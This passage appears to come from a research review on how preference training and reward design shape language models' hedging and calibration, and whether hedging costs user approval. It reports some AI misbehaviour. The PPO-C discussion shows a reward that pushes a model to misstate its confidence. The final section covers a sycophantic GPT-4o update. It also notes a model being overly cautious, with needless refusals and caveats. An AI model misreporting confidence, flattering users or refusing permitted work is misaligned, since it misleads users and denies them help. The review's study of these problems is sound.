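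DPO can sharpen probabilities through its formula. For each pair, it tries to widen the margin m between the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected answers. The strength of the push is proportional to

σ(−m) = 1 / (1 + e^m).

This weight is 0.5 when the margin is 0, about 0.12 when it is 2 and about 0.02 when it is 4. It never reaches zero, so training can keep widening the margin even when the model has no knowledge that would justify a wider one.

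Huang and colleagues tested this by capping the margin, with a lower cap where the starting model was less certain. They trained Mistral 7B on the same preference data with and without the cap, so the difference in results came from the training method. With standard DPO, confident errors rose from 1,630 after one pass through the data to 2,409 after eight. With the cap, there were 1,559 after eight passes, and accuracy was almost 4 points higher. After a single pass, however, the cap reduced confident errors by only 2.4%, so letting the margin widen without limit may matter mainly when developers train on the same pairs for many passes.

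### Supervised examples as another cause

Supervised fine-tuning sharpened Tülu 3's probabilities, but it had the opposite effect in an experiment by Amazon researchers (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026, *Know When You're Wrong*). They started with Qwen3 4B, which had already gone through reinforcement learning, and trained copies of it in three ways on the same data from seven sets of questions with known answers.

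| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| Reinforcement learning | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

Xie and colleagues describe reinforcement learning and DPO as harming the reliability of confidence, but calibration error fell with both. They attribute that improvement to higher accuracy, since neither method made the model's confidence much better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The starting model's AUC of 0.806 shows that a tuned model can retain a useful signal of its errors. For open-ended questions, they got this signal by asking the model whether its answer was correct and reading the probability of "Yes".

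Supervised fine-tuning succeeded here because it rewards a model for matching the frequencies in its examples. If 60% of similar examples have answer A, the model does best by giving A a probability of 0.6. The examples in this experiment came from the same tasks as the test and included questions about whether the model's own answers were right, so the model could learn how often it made mistakes.

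Tülu 3's supervised stage used about 940,000 general examples. Such examples typically pair one prompt with one fluent answer, so the model learns to answer fluently whether or not it knows the facts. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites a 2023 analysis by Zhu and colleagues that identified instruction tuning and synthetic training data as the main causes of poor calibration.

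Training examples can also influence how a model words doubt. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) found that, among models that write out their reasoning, one group used "perhaps" much more on harder problems while another relied on "Wait", and suggests that training data explains the difference. Work reviewed in *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026) found that models trained to imitate another model's reasoning use such words far more often than models that go straight from the base stage to reinforcement learning. It also found that reinforcement learning suppresses steps such as forming hypotheses and backtracking. These findings concern the reasoning before an answer, and a model can hesitate there and still answer plainly.

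In Zhou and colleagues' comparison, the supervised version of GPT-3 favoured hedges when asked for a marker of confidence, and the models favoured boosters only after preference training. This is some evidence that preference training affects tone separately from supervised examples, which may make a model sound assertive on their own if they rarely contain hedges. However, the evidence comes from one old series of models.

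Preference training can also reduce overconfidence when the data favor well-calibrated answers. In *LoVeC* (2025), the confidence scores from a supervised version of Llama 3 8B remained far too high, but DPO on pairs fact-checked by GPT-4o largely corrected this. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) reports similar success with reinforcement learning.

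### How to test whether preferences remove hedges

None of these studies tracked hedging in ordinary answers through every stage of training, or retrained a model on preference data balanced for hedging. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026), which traced inflated confidence scores to a small part of the network, proposes comparing base, supervised and preference-trained versions as a next step.

The models for such a study already exist. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) describes Olmo 3, an open series with separate versions after supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning. The series also includes six versions trained by reinforcement learning directly from the base model, without supervised examples or preference pairs. Researchers could ask all of them the same factual questions, without requesting a marker, and count the hedges. They would need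 to compare questions on which the versions were about equally accurate, to avoid mistaking better knowledge for a change in tone.

To test whether the preferences in the data cause the loss of hedging, researchers could train two copies of Olmo 3's supervised version with DPO. One copy would train on the original pairs, and the other on a selection in which hedged answers won as often as plain ones, with answer length and correctness also balanced. If the first copy lost its hedges and the second kept them, the preferences would be responsible. If both lost them equally, the more likely cause would be sharpening, which can make a model use its most common style almost exclusively.

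## Training models to match tone to confidence, and the cost in helpfulness scores

Developers can counter the penalty for hedging by correcting the reward model, rewarding calibration directly, training a model on how readers react to its answers, giving raters different instructions, or asking the model to hedge. Most of these methods have improved calibration with little change in benchmark scores. It is much less clear whether people like the resulting answers as much as plain ones, because few of the studies asked them.

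### Correcting the reward

Leng and colleagues developed two ways to stop reinforcement learning from favouring high confidence scores. One of them, PPO-M, uses the corrected reward model that lowered Llama 3's stated confidence by about 11 points. (PPO is the reinforcement learning algorithm they used.) They started with ordinary preference pairs and an existing reward model. They made two copies of every answer, one ending in a high confidence score and one in a low score, and trained the reward model further to minimize

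−log σ(r(better, high) − r(better, low)) − log σ(r(worse, low) − r(worse, high)).

The left-hand term rewards high confidence on the better answer of each pair, and the right-hand term rewards low confidence on the worse one, so neither requires anyone to check which answers are true.

Before this training, the reward model for Llama 3 favoured the high-confidence copy for 97% of the better answers and 94% of the worse ones. Afterwards, the figures were 64% and 38%. It still picked the better of two ordinary answers 82% of the time, down from 83%.

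The method treats the better answer in each pair as if it were correct, so when both answers are wrong, the reward model learns to favour high confidence in one of them. The researchers kept only pairs with a clear gap in quality, which should reduce this problem but can't remove it.

Their other method, PPO-C, leaves the reward model alone and changes how training uses its scores. The program removes the confidence line from an answer, gets a score r for the rest, and compares it with a running average a of recent scores. If s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, the final reward is

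r + 2(r − a)(s − 0.5).

Suppose the average is 0.4 and an answer scores 1.2. Stating 0.9 confidence raises the reward to 1.84, while stating 0.2 lowers it to 0.72. For an answer that scores −0.4, stating 0.9 lowers the reward to −1.04, while stating 0.2 raises it to 0.08.

Because this formula makes the reward linear in s, a model maximizes its expected reward by reporting 10 out of 10 when its answer is expected to beat the average, even slightly, and 0 when it is expected to fall short. It has no incentive to report an intermediate value such as 6, even when that value is accurate. Calibration error still fell, probably because the models initially reported near certainty about almost everything, so almost any reduction helped.

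Leng and colleagues also added the PPO-M comparisons to DPO and tested the result on Mistral 7B. Calibration error, averaged over six datasets with and without step-by-step reasoning, fell from 0.36 to 0.22. Training on the same extra pairs with ordinary DPO lowered it to 0.28, so more than half of the improvement came from the additional data.

The researchers checked for a loss of helpfulness on MT-Bench, which has 80 multi-turn questions, and Arena-Hard, which has 500 technical ones. An LLM judge grades the answers on both. Compared with ordinary training, scores changed by −0.13 to +0.11 on MT-Bench's 10-point scale and by −0.9 to +2.5 percentage points on Arena-Hard, where one point is only about five questions. Scores rose about as often as they fell.

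These tests don't normally ask for a confidence score, so the judge presumably saw answers without one. In that case, the results show that the training didn't damage the models' other abilities, but not how a judge, let alone a user, would react to an answer that expresses doubt.

The training method itself may lower helpfulness scores. MT-Bench scores tended to fall when the researchers put the same confidence instruction in a larger share of the training prompts. They attribute this to less varied prompts, which suggests that developers should word the instruction in many different ways.

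### Removing the hedging direction

Fein and colleagues corrected reward models without any further training. A reward model first turns a prompt and answer into a long list of numbers, h, and then turns that list into a score. The researchers averaged h over answers that began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" and over plain versions of the same answers. The difference between the averages, scaled to length 1, is the hedging direction p. They then removed that direction from every answer:

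h′ = h − α(p · h)p, with α usually set to 1.

For example, if p = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (2, 1), then p · h = 2, and subtracting 2p from h gives h′ = (2, 1) − (1.2, 1.6) = (0.8, −0.6). h′ has no component along p, since p · h′ = 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.

In most reward models, the last step computes the score as a weighted sum, r = w · h. The correction then changes the score by −(p · h)(w · p), which removes the effect of h's component along the hedging direction, p. But a hedge can also shift h in other directions that depend on the question and the answer, and those shifts still affect the score.

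That may explain the most encouraging result. After the correction, all five reward models favoured the plain answer on questions where they ranked the right answer first, and the hedged answer where they didn't. The correction shifted the models towards hedged answers overall, but mostly on questions they got wrong.

Matching tone to confidence requires rewarding hedges where the language model's own confidence is low, while the corrected reward favors them where the reward model's confidence is low. These cases will often overlap, since an obscure question is likely to be hard for both models. But if the language model can reliably name the capital of Mauritania and the reward model can't tell whether the answer is right, the corrected reward could train the language model to hedge anyway.

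Average accuracy at picking the better answer on RewardBench 2 was 70.1% both before and after the correction, though Fein and colleagues' formal test only ruled out a loss of 5 points or more, which is a loose standard. They also asked GPT-5.1 to rate the answers on which the original and corrected models disagreed. The corrected models' choices expressed more uncertainty, so the method affects ordinary answers as well as the multiple-choice ones used to find the direction.

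Removing too much can destroy useful information. When the researchers tried a similar correction in their test with low, medium and high confidence labels, full removal raised the correlation between the chosen label and accuracy from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork-Qwen-8B, but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork-Llama-8B. With α at 0.5, Skywork-Llama-8B kept its original correlation. Developers would therefore need to tune the strength for each reward model.

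Fein and colleagues didn't train a language model with the corrected rewards. The unchanged accuracy is a good sign, but it doesn't show how much more the finished model would hedge or how users would respond.

### Rewarding calibration directly

Where a program can check the answer, a developer can reward honest confidence without relying on a judge's taste. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model state a confidence q between 0 and 1 with each answer. They then subtracted the Brier loss from the usual point for a right answer:

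reward = y − (q − y)²,

where y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. They call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards.

Suppose a model has a 60% chance of being right about Nouakchott.

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.20 |
| 0.6 | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| 0.3 | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.27 |

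The honest figure earns the most, so unlike the formula in PPO-C, this one gives the model a reason to say 0.6.

The reward needs the point for a right answer because, with the Brier loss alone, a model could give an absurd answer, state zero confidence and receive no penalty. With the point included, a model that states confidence p in an answer with probability p of being right scores p² on average, so it scores highest by giving the answer most likely to be right.

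The logarithmic score, another standard measure of forecasts, lacks this property. It penalizes a forecaster by the negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened. A model that has a 50% chance of being right and honestly reports it would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average. It would do better by giving the absurd answer with zero confidence, which earns 0.

Damani and colleagues report that the method greatly improved calibration over ordinary reinforcement learning with no loss of accuracy, including on types of questions not in the training data. But they trained the model's numerical confidence score, and its prose could stay as assertive as before. Someone would still have to turn a score of 0.6 into wording such as "I think it's Nouakchott", and Damani and colleagues did not test whether people would like the result.

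### Training on what a reader does with the answer

Two projects from 2024 trained models by scoring how their wording affected a reader. In *LACIE*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal had one language model answer trivia questions while another played a listener that accepted or rejected each answer based on how confident it sounded. They then used DPO to train the answering model on pairs that favoured right answers the listener accepted and wrong answers it rejected.

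Under this scheme, the wrong answer "It's definitely Nouadhibou" is bad because the listener is likely to believe it. "It might be Nouadhibou, but I'm really not sure" is better because the listener will probably look elsewhere. Heavily hedging the correct answer, "Nouakchott", also counts as a failure because the listener rejects something true, so the training discourages hedging everything.

When people took the listener's place, they accepted 47% fewer wrong answers from the trained model and about as many right ones. Developers need this kind of evidence to judge usefulness, because a model that simply hedged more would also have led people to reject more right answers. The result doesn't measure satisfaction, though. People may welcome a warning when deciding whether to accept an answer, but mark it down when voting between two chatbots.

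In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues applied a similar idea to paragraphs of text. They first trained a Llama 2 model on texts containing statements such as "I estimate a 30% chance of…". They then used reinforcement learning, in which a simulated reader used the model's text to assign probabilities to the answers to related questions, and the model received a higher reward when those probabilities were well calibrated. In both automated and human evaluations, the resulting model was better calibrated than models trained only to be factual, with similar accuracy.

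This approach has an advantage over scoring each hedge separately because the reward depends on how a claim affects readers' answers to questions they might ask. Doubt about a minor date does little harm if no reader needs the date, while a confident error about a drug's dose can mislead many. The weak point is the simulated reader, which may interpret "probably" differently from people. *LoVeC* and other later projects have mostly scored claims directly against fact-checks or the model's own confidence, which avoids simulating a reader but no longer measures how the wording affects one.

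### Asking for matched wording

Prompting is the easiest remedy to apply. In *MetaFaith*, Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025) wrote system prompts that describe the model as having an accurate sense of its own uncertainty and tell it to express that uncertainty in words. The most effective prompts also listed phrases with the probabilities people attach to them, such as 0.92 for "almost certain", 0.51 for "about even" and 0.21 for "unlikely".

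The new prompts were tested on 14 models and ten datasets. The average faithfulness score, which measures how well each claim's decisiveness matches the model's internal confidence, rose from 0.52 with a simple request to express uncertainty to 0.66 with the new prompts. Accuracy rose for nine models, stayed the same for one, and fell by 3 or 4 percentage points for the other four.

In a test with four models on one dataset, prompts with the list of phrases but no description of self-awareness produced between half and four-fifths of the gain. Telling a model to be cautious in general did not reliably help. A prompt describing a "shy and bashful" assistant lowered the score for two of five models, raised it for one and left the other two unchanged.

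Some of the improvement could come from hedging more on all questions, since all 14 models averaged below 0.75, the score that a model would get if it were half-sure of every answer.

Better confidence numbers don't guarantee better wording. Liu and colleagues also tested a prompting method designed to calibrate stated confidence, in which a model lists facts and reflects on them before answering. Faithfulness fell sharply, with GPT-4o mini's score dropping from 0.57 to 0.21 on one set of factual questions. Gains from numerical methods such as RLCR and PPO-M may therefore not carry over to tone.

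### What the 83% win rate means

Liu and colleagues report that human raters preferred the MetaFaith answers 83% of the time. Given the instructions to the raters, this figure measures something narrower than how much people prefer matched hedging to the usual style.

Three graduate students in language technology made 120 comparisons, covering 40 questions and three models. They chose the version that conveyed its uncertainty in a more helpful, informative and reliable way. Their instructions were to ignore the correctness and length of the answers. Unlike ordinary raters, they did not say which answer they preferred overall.

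In each comparison, they also saw three answers from each version of the model, which gave them evidence that ordinary raters, who see a single answer, don't have. If the three answers named different people as the screenwriter of a film, the raters could tell that the model was guessing and that a confident tone would be misleading.

Finally, the losing answers came from models that had already received the simple request to express uncertainty, although the paper's abstract calls them "original generations". Some of their hedges were clumsy. Asked who wrote *The New Troy*, GPT-4o mini replied that the author "is uncertain". The author was Alexandre Dumas, so the answer presented the model's uncertainty as a fact about the book. A more natural hedge could easily beat that answer and still lose to an answer with no hedge.

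The three raters agreed closely, which suggests that people can recognize wording that matches a model's confidence when they know what to look for and can see how consistent the model's answers are. A developer could collect preference data the same way, by showing raters several samples and asking about tone separately from overall quality, so that a single vote doesn't decide both.

### Rubrics that compare confidence with correctness

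A rubric for LLM judges can build the same idea into training data at scale. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) did this in *UltraFeedback*, a large preference dataset in which GPT-4 graded the answers. One of its four rubrics asks whether a model's confidence fits its correctness. In simplified form, the scores are:

| Answer | Score |
|---|---|
| Right and confident | 5 |
| Right but unsure | 4 |
| "I don't know" | 3 |
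| Wrong and unsure | 2 |
| Wrong and confident | 1 |

This follows the order that Fein and colleagues proposed for an unbiased reward model, but it encourages hedging less than it seems to. If p is the chance of being right, a confident answer scores 1 + 4p on average, a hedged answer scores 2 + 2p, and "I don't know" scores 3. All three are equal when p is 50%. The confident answer scores highest when p is above 50%, and "I don't know" scores highest when p is below it. At 70%, for example, the averages are 3.8, 3.4 and 3. At 30%, they are 2.2, 2.6 and 3.

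A hedged guess is therefore never the single best choice, even on a rubric meant to reward honest doubt. Hedging could still help in longer answers, since the rubric also gives 5 to a response that precisely flags its own minor mistakes. To make hedging worthwhile in short answers, a developer could lower the score for "I don't know" to 2. Hedging would then beat abstaining whenever confidence is above zero, and beat answering confidently whenever confidence is below 50%.

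The other three rubrics cover helpfulness, truthfulness and following instructions. If a developer averages all four scores, hedging a wrong answer lowers the average when it gains one point for honesty but loses more than one point across the other three.

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) describes how this kind of pipeline gets varied answers to grade. For each prompt, the pipeline randomly assigns each answering model an instruction to focus on being helpful, truthful or honest. The Tülu 3 and Olmo 2 teams used the same approach, so their preference pairs probably included some answers that expressed doubt.

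The honesty rubric seems to have had little or no effect on how well Tülu 3 hedges unprompted. Liu and colleagues measured the faithfulness of the 8-billion-parameter model after each training stage, without asking it to express uncertainty. It scored 0.40 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.40 after DPO and 0.38 after the final stage, so it still didn't hedge well by default. These scores are single averages over ten mixed datasets, and nobody trained a version without the rubric for comparison.

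### Hedging everything

Once training stops penalizing hedges, a model may learn to hedge everywhere. The Brier reward and the listener in *LACIE* both guard against this by penalizing needless doubt on right answers. A corrected reward model or a rubric offers less protection because it scores each answer without a measure of the model's confidence.

*ClaimDiff-RL*, which reports some measurements from image captioning, penalizes hedging in two ways. Its judge had instructions to count a hedge as an error if the image was clear, so "a red or orange car" would lose points if the car was plainly red. A further penalty for blanket hedging multiplies the reward by e^(−0.1 × excess hedges), allowing one hedge for every full 90 words. A 240-word caption may therefore contain two hedges without this penalty. If it contains six, the four extra hedges multiply the reward by e^(−0.4), or about 0.67.

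The penalty roughly halved the trained model's hedging, from 1.75 to 0.89 expressions per 100 words, with little effect on the substance of its captions. False claims fell slightly, from 1.60 to 1.52 per image, while omissions of important facts rose slightly, from 0.76 to 0.80. In a separate comparison with captions by Gemini 3 Pro, the model's overall error count rose slightly.

The same rule would work poorly for factual questions. An answer shorter than 90 words gets no hedge allowance, so "It's probably Nouakchott" would lose about 10% of its reward. The loss would be the same whether the model was 50% or 99% sure, so the rule would bring back the hedge penalty. It also counts words like "about" and "around" as hedges, even in phrases like "about five million people", where a rounded figure may be the most honest one available.

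The allowance for hedging would work better if it depended on the model's internal confidence. A developer could penalize hedges only when the model's sampled answers agree. The Brier reward does this without a separate rule, provided the developer can measure how much doubt the wording conveys.

Penalizing both errors and hedges can also push a model towards saying less. *ClaimDiff-RL* compared its method with judges that gave each caption a single score from 0 to 10 and were told to penalize false claims more than omissions, and to penalize evasive hedging. Models trained on those scores made fewer false claims, but their captions became much shorter and left out more. When the judge had no reference caption, the model's score on a public test of detailed captioning fell from 69.5 to 65.8. A chatbot that changed in the same way would make fewer confident errors and hedge less, but would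 also give fewer of the details that users wanted.

### How much has been measured

The table shows the changes in calibration alongside the nearest available measure of lost helpfulness. For the methods of Leng and colleagues, calibration error is an average calculated from their results on six datasets, with and without step-by-step reasoning, and is compared with the error under ordinary training.

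| Method | Calibration | Helpfulness or accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PPO-M, Llama 3 8B | Error 0.35 → 0.32 | MT-Bench 8.00 → 8.05; Arena-Hard 14.6 → 14.1 |
| PPO-C, Llama 3 8B | Error 0.35 → 0.27 | MT-Bench 8.00 → 7.87; Arena-Hard 14.6 → 13.7 |
| PPO-M, Mistral 7B | Error 0.37 → 0.30 | MT-Bench 7.84 → 7.95; Arena-Hard 10.5 → 9.9 |
| PPO-C, Mistral 7B | Error 0.37 → 0.32 | MT-Bench 7.84 → 7.92; Arena-Hard 10.5 → 11.4 |
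| DPO with confidence comparisons, Mistral 7B | Error 0.36 → 0.22 | MT-Bench 7.83 → 7.85; Arena-Hard 13.4 → 15.9 |
| Removing the hedging direction | Smaller penalty for hedges in all five reward models | RewardBench 2 accuracy 70.1% → 70.1% |
| RLCR | Much better than ordinary reinforcement learning | No loss of accuracy |
| *LACIE* | People accepted 47% fewer wrong answers | People accepted about as many right answers |
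| MetaFaith prompts, 14 models | Faithfulness 0.52 → 0.66 | Average accuracy 40% → 41% |

The measured losses are small and several scores improved, so developers have little reason to fear that training for calibration will make a model less capable. But the right-hand column mostly shows whether a model can still do other tasks. *LACIE* is the only training method in the table for which researchers measured how people responded to the changed tone. None of these studies had ordinary users choose between a confidence-matched answer and a plain one without telling them to judge how the answers expressed doubt.

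Earlier results give a rough idea of what such a test would find. Suppose a model hedges on 20% of questions and is compared with an otherwise identical model that doesn't hedge. Arena voters chose the answer that acknowledged more uncertainty about 41% of the time. If that rate applied to the hedged answers and votes on the identical answers split evenly, the hedging model's overall win rate would be 0.2 × 41% + 0.8 × 50%, or about 48%.

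An LLM judge could penalize hedging more. In the EMBER tests, adding hedges to all of GPT-4o's answers cut its win rate by about 36 points, so hedging a fifth of them might cut it by about 7. Both estimates assume that hedges on doubtful answers are penalized as much as any others, which probably overstates the loss when raters can spot errors. A loss of 2 to 7 points would matter to a company competing for a place on a leaderboard, and the existing studies could easily have missed it.

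## Hedging and user metrics in deployed products

Losing users matters more to a company than losing a few votes on a leaderboard. Researchers have measured how often current models hedge, but they have much less evidence on whether hedging drives users away.

### How current models word their wrong answers

Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, asked five open-weight models 142 factual questions but did not ask them to state their confidence. The models were Nemotron 3 Super, Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B, gpt-oss-120b, Gemma 4 31B and Gemma 3 27B. Two of the researchers coded each answer as hedged ("I think", "might"), assertive ("definitely") or in between.

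The models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. Hedges carried some information, since 64% of hedged answers were wrong, compared with 40% of unhedged ones. But a user who checked every hedged answer and trusted the rest would still miss 75.3% of the errors.

The wording was a weak signal of errors, with an AUC of 0.56, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The AUC was low mostly because of ties, which count as half. In about 70% of pairs with one wrong and one right answer, the model hedged both or neither. It hedged only the wrong answer in about 22% of pairs and only the right one in about 8%.

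The models also rarely flagged guesses about what a question meant. The researchers asked each question again without a key detail, so that "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models asked for the missing detail, or declined to answer, about a third of the time. Otherwise they guessed, and their error rate rose from 39% to 52%. They hedged 27% of their wrong guesses, compared with 22% of their wrong answers to the complete questions, a difference that could be due to chance. Fewer than 6% of the guesses stated an assumption or mentioned that something was missing. A phrase such as "assuming you mean Geronimo" would let the user spot a misunderstanding without making the model sound unsure of its facts.

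The 75.3% figure may be somewhat too high for ordinary use. The researchers told the models to answer "accurately and concisely", which may have discouraged hedges, and turned reasoning off or down to its lowest setting. Their middle category also included words such as "likely" and "generally", so some answers counted as unhedged did express mild doubt. Most of the wrong answers were in a plain tone, and only 2% were assertive.

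Gemma 4 31B left 61% of its wrong answers unhedged, compared with 81% for the older Gemma 3 27B and 83% for Nemotron 3 Super. The published figures don't show whether Gemma 4 also hedged more when it was right. The study didn't include any commercial chatbots, although it did include OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Google's Gemma models.

### Would users leave a chatbot that said "I don't know"?

In a September 2025 essay in *The Conversation*, *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow*, University of Sheffield researcher Wei Xing responds to the proposal by Kalai and colleagues that models should answer only above a stated confidence threshold. Xing accepts that this would reduce hallucinations but thinks it would ruin a consumer product, because users accustomed to confident answers would quickly abandon ChatGPT if it said "I don't know" to even 30% of queries. Xing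 adds that estimating confidence takes extra computation, which is hard to justify for a service that answers millions of everyday questions.

The 30% is better read as a hypothetical than as an estimate of how often a chatbot would have to abstain in everyday use. Xing calls it a conservative estimate based on Kalai and colleagues' analysis of factual uncertainty in training data, but that analysis derives a lower bound on the errors of a model that has only learned to predict text. In their example, if 20% of birthdays appear just once in the training data, the model should get at least 20% of birthday questions wrong. A deployed product can often search the web for a birthday, and people also ask chatbots to rewrite emails, explain concepts and fix code, where isolated facts matter much less.

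Xing's essay cites an air-quality monitoring project in Salt Lake City as evidence that doubt puts people off. When the project's display flagged uncertain measurements, people engaged with it less than when it showed confident readings, even if those readings later proved inaccurate. The essay gives no figures. The flags also appeared during bad weather or equipment calibration, either of which could have affected how many people looked at the display. Even a well-measured effect might not carry over to a chatbot, where the user has asked a question and is waiting for the answer.

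Laboratory evidence supports part of the argument. Participants in Nahar and colleagues' experiment strongly disliked individual abstentions, but they rated the whole system about the same when it abstained on up to 22% of questions. That rate is not far below Xing's 30%, though participants could not switch to a competitor.

A chatbot can also avoid most of those abstentions by giving a hedged guess, such as "I think it's Nouakchott, but I'd check." The user still gets an answer, which is the part of a response people seem to value most and the part missing in Xing's scenario.

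Kalai and colleagues respond to the related claim that only larger models can avoid hallucinations by saying that calibration takes much less computation than accuracy, and that a small model can detect its limits more easily. A model with no ability in Māori can simply report that, while a model with some ability has to estimate how reliable its answers are. This addresses only part of Xing's objection, because a company that estimated confidence by repeated sampling would still pay for every sample. Training a model to express its confidence in a single answer would avoid most of that cost.

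### A model that abstains and a model that guesses

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, a report on the model's safety and performance, includes a comparison that shows how much abstention can change a model's errors. It uses the short factual questions of SimpleQA. Kalai and colleagues give the first three rows of the table, and the last is calculated from those rows.

| | GPT-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
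|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |
| Share of attempted answers that were right | 46% | 24% |

The older o4-mini is 2 percentage points more accurate than GPT-5-thinking-mini, but it makes almost three times as many errors. If each wrong answer lost even a twentieth of the credit earned by a right one, GPT-5-thinking-mini would score higher. Abstention may not explain the whole difference, because these are two different models. Still, a developer who replaced o4-mini with GPT-5-thinking-mini would get 2 fewer right answers and 49 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions.

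People judging one answer at a time might well prefer o4-mini to GPT-5-thinking-mini. If they rated right answers, wrong answers and unexplained abstentions as Nahar and colleagues' participants did, o4-mini would average about 3.1 out of 5 and GPT-5-thinking-mini about 2.2.

The 52% abstention rate doesn't tell us how often ChatGPT users would see "I don't know", because SimpleQA consists of questions that are difficult for models and the figures are for a small model. OpenAI also didn't publish satisfaction or usage figures with the comparison, so it shows the benefit of abstaining but not whether abstaining makes users less satisfied or less likely to use the product.

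Press coverage from the time offers only anecdotes. In August 2025, a ChatGPT user's post went viral after GPT-5 replied, "I don't know – and I can't reliably find out." The user thanked OpenAI for it. TechRadar's *ChatGPT 5 is finally saying 'I don't know'* suggested that such replies could make people trust the model's other answers more, but warned that some would see them as failures because they don't realize the alternative is an invented answer. One popular post is weak evidence of how a typical user reacts, especially after many such replies.

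ChatGPT's later growth is also weak evidence against Xing's prediction. By August 2026, a year after GPT-5's release, 1 billion people were using ChatGPT every week, according to OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026). A somewhat greater tendency to admit ignorance evidently didn't destroy the product. But OpenAI hasn't reported how often ChatGPT abstains in ordinary conversations, and the rate could be far below 30%. The models' many other improvements that year could also have outweighed any losses from abstention.

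### What companies ask of their models

OpenAI and Anthropic both tell their models to express doubt when they have it. In its *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI prefers a model that indicates uncertainty or asks for clarification to one that confidently gives information that may be wrong. The spec combines fixed rules with defaults that users or developers can override. The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, lists "Express uncertainty" among the defaults in the February 2025 version. A company that builds a product on an OpenAI model could therefore tell it to leave out hedges or add more.

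In August 2026, OpenAI added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*.

Anthropic's guidelines come closer to describing a confidence-matched style. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) ask Claude to avoid conveying beliefs with more or less confidence than it has. They also reject help that is "watered-down" or "hedge-everything", and consider deliberately vague answers dishonest when they are meant to avoid controversy or placate someone. They say honesty should generally take priority when it conflicts with helpfulness. But they count excessive caution as a real drawback, so a developer following this document would try to remove hedges from answers that Claude is sure of.

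A trained model may not meet these goals. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, describe OpenAI's guidelines as a "north star" that the company is still bringing its models closer to. Their tests measure how well models follow the guidelines as a whole, so a good overall score could hide poor performance on hedging, one of many behaviours the guidelines cover.

### What companies change in their products

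OpenAI's announcements of new ChatGPT models emphasize directness more than admitting doubt. In March 2026, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's most-used model after feedback that the previous version could be overly cautious or preachy. In the announcement, *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), it promises fewer refusals and unnecessary caveats. In the main example, a user asks for help with trajectory calculations for long-distance archery. The old model opens with a long explanation of what it can't help with, while the new one starts on the problem. The difference concerns safety rather than whether the model knows the physics, so the update may not be a direct response to a hedge penalty.

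In the same announcement, OpenAI promises less "overly declarative phrasing", so it wasn't simply making the model more assertive. It also reports that the hallucination rate on questions about subjects such as medicine, law and finance fell by about 27% when the model could use the web and by about 20% when it couldn't. A model that makes fewer mistakes has reason to hedge less, so fewer caveats could partly reflect better knowledge.

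Later updates continued in the same direction. In May 2026, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026) introduced a default model with clearer and more concise answers. In August, OpenAI changed GPT-5.6 Sol to respond more directly and leave out unhelpful detail. OpenAI's example for that update comes closer to the hedging studied in the experiments. A user asks whether they can cycle to the beach in San Francisco after work "without getting soaked". The older model begins "Probably yes" and later mentions that coastal mist could leave the rider feeling damp. The newer one begins "Yes — you should stay dry" and doesn't mention the mist.

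OpenAI calls the newer answer stronger because it deals with the real question first and keeps only the details the rider needs. Whether it also matches the model's confidence better depends on the forecast. In the follow-up message, the newer model gives the chance of rain as 0%. If the model had that figure from the start, changing "Probably" to "Yes" removed needless doubt. With a 30% chance of rain, the same change would have made the answer misleading. A single example can't show whether the update removed only needless hedges. OpenAI also reports that responses with at least one factual error were 68% less common than with GPT-5.5 Instant in an internal test of financial, medical and legal questions, but it doesn't say how many of the answers that were still wrong were hedged.

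By October 2026, the standard models in ChatGPT's chat tab were GPT-6 Sol on the Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise plans and GPT-6 Luna on the Free and Go plans. That month's entries in OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* cover features such as interactive answers and audio uploads but don't mention how the models express doubt.

None of these announcements reports an A/B test comparing users' satisfaction, return visits or task success when they get hedged answers rather than plain ones. OpenAI does run experiments on its users. In August 2024, it released a version of GPT-4o that users tended to prefer in experiments, but said it couldn't yet describe in detail how the responses differed. In January 2026, it shortened one model's thinking time because users preferred faster answers. It didn't publish the data behind either change.

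Because users prefer fast replies, a chatbot that checked its confidence by sampling ten answers before replying might annoy them with the delay, even if they didn't mind the hedge. To separate the two effects, an A/B test would need to keep response times equal.

### When approval and quality diverge

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o four days after announcing it because the model had become sycophantic. OpenAI later explained that it had given too much weight to short-term feedback, and that users in small-scale tests had seemed to like the update. The episode shows that a company can get a favourable A/B test result and still release a worse model. The same could happen with an update that removes useful hedges.

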